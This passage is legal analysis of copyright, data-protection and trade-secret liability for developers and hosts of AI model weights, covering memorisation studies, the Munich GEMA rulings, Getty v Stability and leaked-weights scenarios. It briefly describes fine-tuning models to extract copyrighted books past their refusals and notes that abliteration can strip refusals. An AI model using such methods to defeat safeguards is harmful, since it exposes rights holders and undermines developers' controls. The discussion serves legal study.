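Developers train their models to refuse requests for long passages from copyrighted books, and some also filter the answers. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether the passages were still in the weights. They used 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors and three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. They cut the books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each, and trained the models further to expand summaries into full excerpts. Then they gave the models summaries from books they had kept out of this further training,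 and collected 100 answers to each. The main measure was

coverage = (words of the book inside a matching run of at least five words) / (all words of the book)

They did not count phrases that the summary itself had supplied.

Before the further training, GPT-4o covered 7.36% of a book on average, and no match was longer than 26 words. When the researchers trained the models on one author, usually Haruki Murakami, and tested them on others, average coverage was 48.5%. The longest match in the study exceeded 460 words.

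The average overstates the effect. About 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, which have little legal weight individually, and 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. Coverage also pools 100 answers per excerpt, so no user would receive half a novel at once. The results are more serious for particular books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

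The text of these books was probably already in the weights before the further training. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led the models to reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami did, while training on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues could check this explanation with Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published both the raw model and the version trained as an assistant. Coverage was 92.0% in the raw model, with a match of up to 2,680 words, and between 10.5% and 24.5% in the assistant version. Further training the assistant version on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

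A repository host passes on weights without the developer's output filters, such as the one that blocked some of Gemini's answers in the study. Abliteration can also remove a model's refusals.

### GEMA v OpenAI and GEMA v Suno

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers had put simple questions to ChatGPT, such as what the words of a named song were, and received slightly altered versions of the lyrics. The Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the editorial headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official text of the judgment, the reasoning ran as follows:

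1. The lyrics were in the training data, and simple prompts brought them out again. A comparison of the two texts was enough to prove memorisation.
2. German law treats a work as copied if someone has fixed it in physical form and people can perceive it, at least indirectly. Stored parameters meet this test, even if they break the work up and nobody can point to a separate record of it.
3. The exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, allows copying to prepare training data. It does not allow memorised copies in the model, because these do more than prepare an analysis.
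4. OpenAI, rather than the user, was responsible for the answers. A user who deliberately provokes a copy might take over that responsibility, but nobody does so with a simple question.

The court said that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it did not need to decide exactly how memorisation works. It also refused to extend the mining exception by analogy because, as PwC's *LG München* summarises, authors would have received no payment and would have borne a risk that came entirely from OpenAI's side.

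OpenAI has appealed, and the case was still pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI argues that its models store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, and that they generate new answers from learned statistical patterns, as reported in Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the purpose of the mining exception.

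OpenAI's description of training is accurate, but it doesn't fully answer the court's point. A compressed music file also contains only numbers, which software turns into sound, and it can still be a copy of a song. The harder question is how much the user has to contribute before the model outputs the work. A model that reproduces a novel from its first few words is similar to the music file. If a user has to supply half of a text to get the other half, it is much less clear that the model contains the work.

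The same court tested this boundary in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, decided on 31 July 2026. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody or harmony, and Suno produced recognisable versions of six well-known pieces. According to LG München I (2026), they entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and GEMA selected the clearest results. For "Mambo No. 5", four attempts were enough. In its press release, republished by DATEV, the court rules out chance because the pieces are long and complex. That reasoning is persuasive for "Mambo No. 5" but less so for a result chosen from 176 attempts. This judgment is not final either.

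### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite result. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability AI did not deny that the training had involved copying Getty's pictures, but its witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the training had run on servers outside the UK. British copyright does not extend to copying abroad, so Getty dropped its claim about training. It also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability AI agreed to block the relevant prompts.

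The remaining claim was secondary infringement, which means importing, possessing or dealing in an "infringing copy" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is one (Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act defines "infringing copy" to include articles whose making would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. Getty argued that this definition covered the model, even if it retained no pictures.

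Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work (Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*). She found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

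She gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty was due to argue the appeal before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and there appears to be no judgment yet.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on finding its pictures in the weights. Liu and colleagues think the English court might well have found infringement if the evidence had shown that the model retained copies. That seems right, but Carlini's group found few near copies, which suggests that Getty would have had trouble proving retention for most of its library.

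Getty's argument on appeal would affect hosts more widely than the Munich rulings. If the Court of Appeal accepts it, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it, even if it has memorised nothing. Even if Getty loses, a claimant in England could try to prove that a particular model contains a particular work.

The EU Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a model's finished weights contain a copy of the works used to train it. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended leaving out the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Society for Computers & Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots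 using online news articles*). He added that the mining exception should in principle cover training if the developer had lawful access and the rights holder had not opted out (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026), but this does not settle the question about weights. His advice does not bind the Court, which is due to rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026).

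### What each kind of host does with a memorised work

If a court finds that a model contains a protected work, ordinary hosting involves several acts that copyright law reserves to the work's owner.

| Kind of host | Copying | Distributing or making available |
|---|---|---|
| Repository host | Stores the file and makes backups and mirrors | Lets the public download the file |
| Inference host | Loads the weights onto its own machines; may make another copy with each answer that contains a protected passage | Sends those answers to customers; on the Munich court's view, already makes the work available by offering the model |
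| Compute host | Provides the disk to which the customer copies the weights; may copy them itself when it makes backups or moves the customer's machine | Usually nothing itself, though the customer may offer the model to the public |

A download counts as distribution in the United States. In the EU, distribution means passing on physical copies, so a download falls under the right of communication to the public, which includes making a work available online. British law also protects communication to the public. Its rules on secondary infringement could apply to a host that possesses an infringing copy in the course of business and has reason to know that the copy is infringing.

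The copying column shows what happens on the host's machines, not who is legally responsible for it. American courts generally ask whose deliberate act made the copy, and when a user uploads a file to an automated system, that act is usually the user's. Hosts may also be protected from liability for material that their users upload. An inference host that chooses a model, installs it and sells the answers is least able to argue that someone else is responsible.

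According to the court's statement of facts in the Suno case, Suno's model was on an external provider's servers, some of them in Germany to reduce the delay for German users. GEMA argued that it did not matter if Suno had left the choice of region to the provider. The court treated the model on the German servers as a copy made in Germany and held Suno responsible. The provider was not a defendant, so the judgment does not settle whether it would also have been liable. But the order also forbids Suno from having third parties copy the works, so Suno cannot comply by leaving the storage to its supplier.

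Server locations matter because copyright is territorial. Liu and colleagues point out that if weights contain copies, a developer who trained the model lawfully in one country can still infringe by distributing it in another. The same applies to a host that copies a model to data centres around the world. Moving the files out of Germany would end the copying there, but the host would still be communicating to the German public if people in Germany could use the model.

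### Pirated training data in Bartz and Kadrey

How a developer acquired its training data is a separate question from whether the model reproduces that data. A model can recite books that its developer bought, and training on pirated books does not necessarily produce a model that recites them. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases involving pirated books. Both found that training the models at issue was fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses.

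In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent central library. Judge William Alsup assessed each use separately. He ruled that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. He ruled that downloading pirated books to build the library was not fair use, and that Anthropic's later use of some of them for training did not excuse it.

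Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude's weights contained compressed copies of the books. That assumption did not change his conclusion about training, partly because the plaintiffs did not claim that infringing passages had reached users, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. A host that runs leaked or open weights without such software could not rely on that part of his reasoning.

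*Kadrey v. Meta* concerned books that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloads together with that purpose and ruled for Meta. He stressed that the 13 authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In other cases, he thought, large numbers of competing machine-written books might well defeat the fair use defence. In testing, Llama reproduced no more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. Taylor Wessing notes that the judge did not analyse whether the weights were copies. His ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent.

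Anthropic settled *Bartz* for 1.5 billion dollars. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure but dates the agreement to July 2026, although the parties announced it in September 2025. The settlement provided about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 480,000 works and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not to delete or retrain any model. The authors gave up claims over past conduct but not over what the models might produce, and Anthropic received no licence for future training.

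In the Suno case, the Munich court applied American law to training done in the United States and rejected fair use. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's users could obtain music substantially similar to the originals. American courts do not have to follow a German court's reading of their law, but the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did leave open cases where users could obtain such outputs.

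### When a court or regulator can order a model destroyed

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court that has found infringement to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. A claimant could argue that a model falls into either category. The New York Times requested such an order in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. The order is discretionary, and a court would probably consider whether a filter, a payment or retraining could repair the harm, particularly if the memorised works account for a tiny part of what the model can do.

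German courts can also order the destruction of unlawful copies, unless this would be disproportionate. The court did not order this in either Munich case. In both, it told the company to stop reproducing the works in its models, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that compliance may require filters, licences or retraining. A filter affects only the model's answers, so unless OpenAI obtains a licence, it may have to keep the existing models off German servers to comply with the part of the order about copies inside them.

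British law poses a more direct risk to a host. If someone has an infringing copy in their possession, custody or control in the course of business, the copyright owner can ask the court to order them to hand it over, and then to order its destruction. This applies even if they did not make the copy. For now, *Getty* protects a host whose model stores no works.

Regulators have already made companies delete models, mainly over personal data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition, and had to delete the models it had developed with their photographs. A 2022 settlement required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. These orders applied to the companies named in them, so if a developer under such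 an order had already published its weights, copies would remain on a repository host, and the regulator would need a separate basis for acting against the host.

### Personal data and EDPB Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, it adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Opinion guides the authorities in applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though a court could disagree with it. Opinions adopted since Brexit do not bind the British regulator, which applies a similar law.

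The GDPR applies to a stored model only if it contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store any, so unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The European Data Protection Board did not accept this as a general rule. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set from the model, and also very unlikely that queries would produce such data. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

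A leak can change whether a model counts as anonymous. The Board recognised that a model available to the whole world may need stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a company's employees can use. If the developer relied on restricted access and filters to keep the model from revealing personal data, those measures would no longer work once outsiders had the weights.

The Opinion then considers what happens if the developer processed personal data unlawfully during training:

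| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer deploys the model itself, and personal data remain in it | Authorities decide case by case, partly according to whether training and deployment have separate purposes |
| Another company deploys the model, and personal data remain in it | Authorities consider whether that company made an appropriate check before using the model |
| The developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone deployed it | The unlawful training does not affect later use, though the GDPR still covers any new personal data, such as users' questions |

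The check in the second situation matters most to a host. The deployer should find out where the training data came from and whether the model resulted from a breach of the GDPR, particularly if an authority or court has already said so. The depth of the check depends on the risk to the people concerned. For some high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. The Board regards this declaration as relevant but not conclusive.

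If an authority announces that a developer trained a model on unlawfully collected posts from a patients' forum, and an inference host starts selling access to the model a month later, the host could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing. If nobody has ruled on the model, the host might read the developer's account of its data, search for decisions against the developer, ask about anything that looks doubtful and keep a record of the answers, none of which requires access to the training data.

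This duty falls on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. An inference host that offers a model as its own service is often a controller for at least part of the processing. A compute host usually acts on its customer's instructions, so the customer would have to make the check. The Opinion is less helpful for repository hosts because it covers developing and deploying models rather than storing them for others.

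A deployer of leaked weights may have no description of the training data and no developer willing to answer questions. The deployer could test whether the model reproduces personal data, but finding none would not show how the developer had obtained the training data. If the test did produce personal data, the deployer would find it very hard to show that it had made an appropriate check.

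## Trade secret and criminal liability for serving leaked weights

A developer whose copyright claim may fail usually has a stronger trade secret claim, because trade secret law protects information for being secret and valuable. The developer does not have to show that a person chose the weights or that they express anything. Weights can qualify even though they are purely functional, since industrial formulas and processes are typical trade secrets.

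A trade secret claim is weaker than a copyright claim in two ways. A host is liable only if it knew or should have known that the weights were wrongfully obtained or disclosed, and the developer can lose trade secret protection altogether once the weights are public.

### What the developer has to prove

The main American statute for civil claims is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, whose key terms are in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets a minimum standard for national laws. The UK implemented it in 2018, before leaving the EU, and kept its older claim for breach of confidence.

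| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it |
| Value | Economic value that comes from secrecy | Commercial value that comes from secrecy |
| Protection | The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret | The holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret |
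| Wrongful act | Acquisition, or disclosure or use without consent | Unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure, including dealing in infringing goods |
| Knowledge of a later recipient | Knew or had reason to know of the wrong | Knew or ought to have known of the wrong |

The weights of a closed commercial model should easily meet the first two tests before a leak. To meet the third, the developer needs evidence that it took steps to protect them. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends confidentiality agreements, access limited to what each employee needs, and checks of security logs when someone leaves. These measures only have to be reasonable. A successful theft doesn't prove that they were inadequate, since otherwise no owner could ever sue a thief.

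Meta's trade secret position on the original LLaMA was weaker than Mistral's on miqu, because Meta had sent the files to approved applicants at many institutions. A court would ask whether the licence required those applicants to keep the weights secret or only restricted how they used them. Mistral had given a watermarked copy of miqu to an early-access customer, which looks more like a controlled disclosure.

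Under the American definition, improper means include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent development. Courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation can violate the Act, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026).

### An innocent upload followed by a warning

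Suppose a developer has never released a model. On 1 March a former employee uploads the weights to a repository host under an invented name. On 3 March an inference host downloads them and starts selling access. On 10 March the developer writes to both hosts, identifies the file by its digest and explains that the employee stole it. Both hosts are still serving the model on 20 March. Leaving aside any immunity for material that users upload, the American rules apply as follows:

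1. Acquisition is unlawful only if the recipient knew or had reason to know, when acquiring the secret, that someone had obtained it by improper means. Neither host had reason to know this when the files arrived.
2. For disclosure and use, the United States Code tests knowledge "at the time of disclosure or use". The hosts are therefore probably not liable for what they did before 10 March, unless something else had already revealed the theft.
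3. After the letter, both have reason to know that the weights came from someone who took them improperly. Further downloads and answers can then be unlawful, even though the hosts received the files innocently.

The Act has a separate rule for secrets obtained by accident or mistake, such as a file that the developer publishes through a packaging error. A recipient is liable for using or disclosing the secret if it learned of the mistake before a "material change" in its position. An inference host that had bought machines and signed customers for the model before learning of the mistake could argue that its position had changed. This exception does not cover stolen weights.

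EU law leads to a similar result. A host's use or disclosure of a trade secret is unlawful if the host knew or ought to have known at the time that the secret came, directly or indirectly, from someone using or disclosing it unlawfully. The Directive's preamble mentions a person who acquires a secret in good faith and later receives a notice from its holder. In English law, a duty of confidence also depends on what the recipient knows or ought to appreciate, and a later notice can create that duty.

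Neither the DTSA nor the Directive gives a host a fixed period to investigate. Making the repository private stops further downloads while the host checks the claim, and keeps the files as evidence.

### Running and offering the weights

The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not define "use". American courts often follow the Restatement of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of the law, which counts as use any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure the owner or enrich the user. Selling answers generated with leaked weights fits that description well.

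A host might rely on *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010). Intel ran software that the vendor had allegedly built with Silvaco's secret source code, but Intel did not have the source code. A California appeals court held that Intel had not used the secret, and compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without using the recipe.

The comparison with Intel helps an inference host's customers, who receive only the model's answers. It helps the host much less, because the weights themselves are the secret and the host loads them for every answer. If the developer claimed only its training method as a secret, the host's position would be closer to Intel's, since the host can run the model without knowing how it was trained.

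Offering a secret file to the public is disclosure in the ordinary sense, at least once somebody downloads it. A repository host can argue that the uploader made the disclosure and that the host's system responded automatically. That argument weakens once staff have read a warning and decided to leave the file online. A host that stores the file in a private repository may be neither using nor disclosing it.

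A compute host that rents a machine to someone running leaked weights is less directly involved in the wrongdoing, because the customer is the one using the trade secret and the host usually cannot see it. If a warning identified the customer and the machine, the host would know about the use, but the developer would still have to show that renting out the machine made the host responsible for it.

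### What *xAI v. OpenAI* adds on knowledge

In 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued OpenAI after eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. Two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly took source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the trade secret claims on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she found allegations about OpenAI's own conduct "notably absent".

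Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains how an early success made xAI's case harder. xAI obtained a court order that temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work there, the court had no basis to infer that OpenAI had used whatever he took.

The amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The first page of his slides was marked "confidential material", and xAI alleged that they described its training methods for Grok 4. Judge Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she identified an innocent explanation at each step from the label to OpenAI's knowledge:

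- Li might have used the slides as private notes, without showing or reading out the label.
- OpenAI's engineers might have thought that "confidential" referred to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.
- Even if they knew that the material was xAI's, they might have thought it merely sensitive rather than a trade secret.

She contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), where the defendant had allegedly received a report marked with Genentech's name and the words "Confidential" and "Internal Only", and been told not to show it to others.

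A model file has no cover page, but the contrast between the two cases suggests what a useful warning would contain. The developer should identify the exact file, say that it owns the model and has kept it secret, and explain how it knows the release was unauthorised. No court appears to have ruled on such a warning to a model host, so the following estimates are based on the statute and these two cases.

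| What the host receives | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| An anonymous comment that a model is "stolen" | Weak by itself, though a reason to look at the repository |
| A model card that describes the weights as leaked | Strong evidence against the host once staff have read it |
| A copyright notice that does not mention secrecy | Shows that the developer objects, but not necessarily that the weights are secret |
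| A letter with the file's digest and a credible account of the theft | Probably gives the host reason to know |
| A public statement confirming the leak but tolerating the copy | Gives the host knowledge, but may also amount to consent |

In the last row, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, asked the uploader of miqu for credit but did not demand its removal. The DTSA recognises implied consent, so a repository host could plausibly rely on his response until Mistral objected. An inference host that wanted to sell access to miqu would have a weaker argument, because Mensch's request for credit did not address commercial use.

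Judge Lin also held that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known it was hearing secrets, because acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct and OpenAI had only received them. This reasoning helps a repository host, whose servers accept uploads automatically, more than an inference host, which selects and downloads a model. But it protects the repository host only from a claim of acquisition, and a host that keeps offering the file after a warning may be liable for disclosure, which is a separate wrong.

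Judge Lin's decision does not bind other courts, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed. The case also concerned a job interview, and Judge Lin was reluctant to make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about past work. A host that sells access to a suspicious model cannot invoke that concern.

Apple's July 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleges much more active conduct. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), Apple claims that a former engineer kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also claims that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. These allegations are unproven, but the conduct they describe is closer than Li's presentation to that of an inference host that deliberately seeks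 out a leaked model.

### Proving that a host used the weights

Stolen source code or training methods are hard to trace in a competitor's finished model. Beck Reed Riden describes other technical cases in which claimants used indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company's expert testified that a rival could not have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after an employee left. The court relied on this testimony when it granted a preliminary injunction. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a claim survived because the two companies' programs allegedly had the same unusual bugs.

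Leaked weights are easier to trace than methods, because the developer can compare a suspect copy with its own files or query an inference host and examine the answers. A strong result before the lawsuit would give the developer the kind of fact that xAI lacked. It would prove that the host used the weights but not that it knew they were leaked, so the developer should also keep a record of its warning to the host and of tests showing that the host kept serving the weights afterwards.

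The DTSA lets a court order a claimant who sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees, but losing the case is not enough to prove bad faith. In July 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, according to Mondaq.

### Infringing goods in EU law

The Directive also covers people who deal in infringing goods, which it defines as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a trade secret that was unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. Producing these goods, offering them or placing them on the market, or importing, exporting or storing them for those purposes, counts as unlawful use if the person knew or ought to have known that the secret had been used unlawfully.

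A phone with a leaked model installed is a clear example of a product that benefits significantly from a trade secret, but derived models are more relevant to hosts. If a developer trained a leaked model further and sold the result, the new weights would also benefit significantly from the secret. A host that stored them for sale could be liable after a warning, even if it never handled the original file.

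A downloadable model might not count as "goods". In *Software Incubator* (2021), the EU Court of Justice treated software supplied by download with a permanent licence as goods, but it was interpreting a directive on commercial agents. Free downloads and API access are further from the facts of that case. The developer often will not need the goods rule, because a lightly modified copy still contains most of the secret and the host uses or discloses it directly. The rule matters more for a product that was made using leaked weights but no longer contains them.

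### Whether the secret survives a public leak

Someone who steals model weights can make them available worldwide within an hour. Some American rulings from the early years of the web treated this kind of publication as ending trade secret protection. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal court in Virginia held that information posted on the internet is effectively in the public domain. The Church of Scientology documents in that case had been online for about ten days, but they had also been available in an open court file.

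In a related case against the internet provider Netcom, a California judge reached a similar conclusion more reluctantly. He recognised that an anonymous person with no money could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody worth suing. The poster could not rely on his own postings to argue that the material was already public, but earlier postings by others could still make it so.

Later courts looked more closely at how far the information had spread. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) concerned a program that revealed how to get around the encryption on DVDs. A California appeals court accepted that an obscure or brief posting need not destroy a secret if the secret does not become generally known to competitors and others who could profit from it. The association had sued less than three months after the program appeared online, but it still lost its preliminary injunction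 because the program had been copied so widely.

The closest case to a model leak is *United States v. Genovese* (2005). After part of the source code for Microsoft Windows leaked onto the internet, William Genovese offered a copy for sale. He argued that the code was no longer secret because other people had already posted it. A federal court in New York refused to dismiss the charge, reasoning that a secret can survive an illicit release if it does not become generally known. The court also noted that Genovese himself had advertised the code as hard to find, so the ruling is less useful to a developer whose leaked weights are easy to find through a search.

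English courts have also distinguished between limited publication and general availability. In 2009 the High Court kept in place an injunction covering Barclays tax documents that the *Guardian* had put online for a few hours, although copies were available elsewhere on the internet. In the *Spycatcher* litigation of the 1980s, by contrast, the House of Lords refused to continue restrictions on newspapers because the book was already on sale around the world.

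Judging by these cases, whether leaked model weights remain a trade secret depends on how long the files are available and who obtains them. The secret has a reasonable chance of surviving a day of exposure if few people downloaded the file, the host removed it and the developer acted at once. It would be lost if BitTorrent users had already made thousands of copies by then. Download counts and access logs would be important evidence.

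If leaked weights had been on a popular repository host for a month, the developer would usually struggle to show that they were still secret. Competitors would have had ready access, and others would probably have compressed or merged the model, as they did with miqu. After a year the weights would almost certainly no longer be secret, and a developer that had known about the copy and done nothing would also find it hard to prove that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them.

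Developers can counter that the American definition of a trade secret excludes information that others can readily ascertain through "proper means", and downloading a file known to be stolen does not seem proper. But the definition also excludes generally known information, however people learned it, and the online cases mostly depended on whether the information was actually available. The developers' argument is therefore strongest in the first days after a leak, before it becomes general knowledge in the field.

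A leak may destroy only part of what was secret. The miqu files contained rounded weights, so Mistral could argue that the more precise originals remained secret, along with its training data and methods. But keeping the originals secret might be worth little if the rounded copy performed almost as well.

A host can still be liable for distributing the weights while they were secret, even if they later become public. If it knowingly distributed them two days after the leak, it can owe damages for that day even if the whole industry has them by day thirty. It would have difficulty using the weights' publicity as a defence if it caused that publicity itself after receiving a warning. A host that first received the file on day thirty would have a much better defence, because the developer might by then have no secret left to protect.

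### Injunctions, damages and seizure

The developer most urgently needs an order to stop distribution. An American court can prohibit actual or threatened misappropriation and require steps to protect the secret. EU courts can also order a defendant to destroy or hand over electronic files containing the secret. These orders do little about copies that other people have already downloaded.

An EU court can let a host pay compensation instead of ordering it to stop if the host acted innocently at first, the order would cause it disproportionate harm, and payment would be reasonably satisfactory for the developer. This might suit a company that had built one product around a leaked model, but compensation is a poor substitute for an order to stop when the developer's entire business depends on keeping the weights closed.

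Under American law, damages cover the developer's actual loss plus any of the defendant's profit not already counted in that loss. The court can instead base damages on a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, it can add up to twice the basic award. For example, if an inference host's service costs the developer 3 million dollars in sales and earns another 1 million from customers the developer would never have had, the basic award is 4 million dollars and the maximum total is 12 million. Evidence that the host ignored a clear warning would help the developer prove wilfulness, and a documented, honest investigation would help the host dispute it.

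The DTSA also allows a court to order a surprise seizure in extraordinary circumstances, such as when the defendant would destroy or hide the files if notified. The developer must show that the target probably misappropriated the secret by improper means or conspired to do so. A host that innocently accepted an upload does not fit this description, so an ordinary injunction is the more realistic risk.

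### Theft of trade secrets and the conviction of Linwei Ding

The American criminal offences cover more acts than the civil claim but require a guiltier state of mind. Under the provisions that begin with the United States Code's *Economic espionage*, it can be a crime to copy, upload or transmit a trade secret without authorisation, or merely to receive or possess one. For ordinary trade secret theft, prosecutors must show all of the following about a host that possesses stolen weights:

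- It knew that someone had stolen the weights or obtained them without authorisation.
- It intended to turn them to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner.
- It intended to injure the owner or knew that its conduct would do so.

Economic espionage applies when the intended beneficiary is a foreign power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). It does not require intent to injure the trade secret's owner.

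A host that should have known about a theft but did not is therefore at risk of a civil claim, not a conviction. A host that deliberately avoids finding out is at greater risk. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court treated defendants as having knowledge if they believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspects a model is stolen and tells staff not to open the developer's letters could fall within that rule.

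An individual can face up to 10 years in prison for trade secret theft and up to 15 for economic espionage. An organisation can be fined up to 5 million dollars for theft or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided, so if stolen weights saved a company 100 million dollars, the fine could reach 300 million.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, states that he stole thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China.

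Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023, and that prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google was thus both the victim and the company storing the stolen copies. The case shows that prosecutors can win a conviction over AI secrets, but because the defendant was the person who took them, it gives little guidance on a host that finds stolen files on its servers, particularly if an outsider put them there.

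Criminal liability also depends on the weights still being secret, but American courts have allowed attempt and conspiracy charges when the defendant only believed they were secret. Staff who discover a theft can report it under the United States Code, which protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime.

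### Computer misuse and stolen property

An intruder who copies weights from a developer's server commits a computer crime in all three jurisdictions. A host that receives the files later took no part in the intrusion unless it helped plan it. In the United States, even an insider who leaks weights may not have committed this offence, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* (2021) that someone entitled to obtain information from a computer does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing that information. The employee who leaked miqu might therefore have breached a duty of secrecy without violating the Act.

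The National Stolen Property Act, an American law against moving or receiving stolen goods, also applies poorly to files. In 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded the bank's secret trading code to a server in Germany. A federal appeals court reversed his conviction under the Act in 2012, holding that code taken only in electronic form was not "goods". It also reversed his conviction for trade secret theft because the bank did not intend to sell the system. Congress closed the second gap the same year by extending the offence from secrets related to products to those related to services, including a closed model that customers use only through an API.

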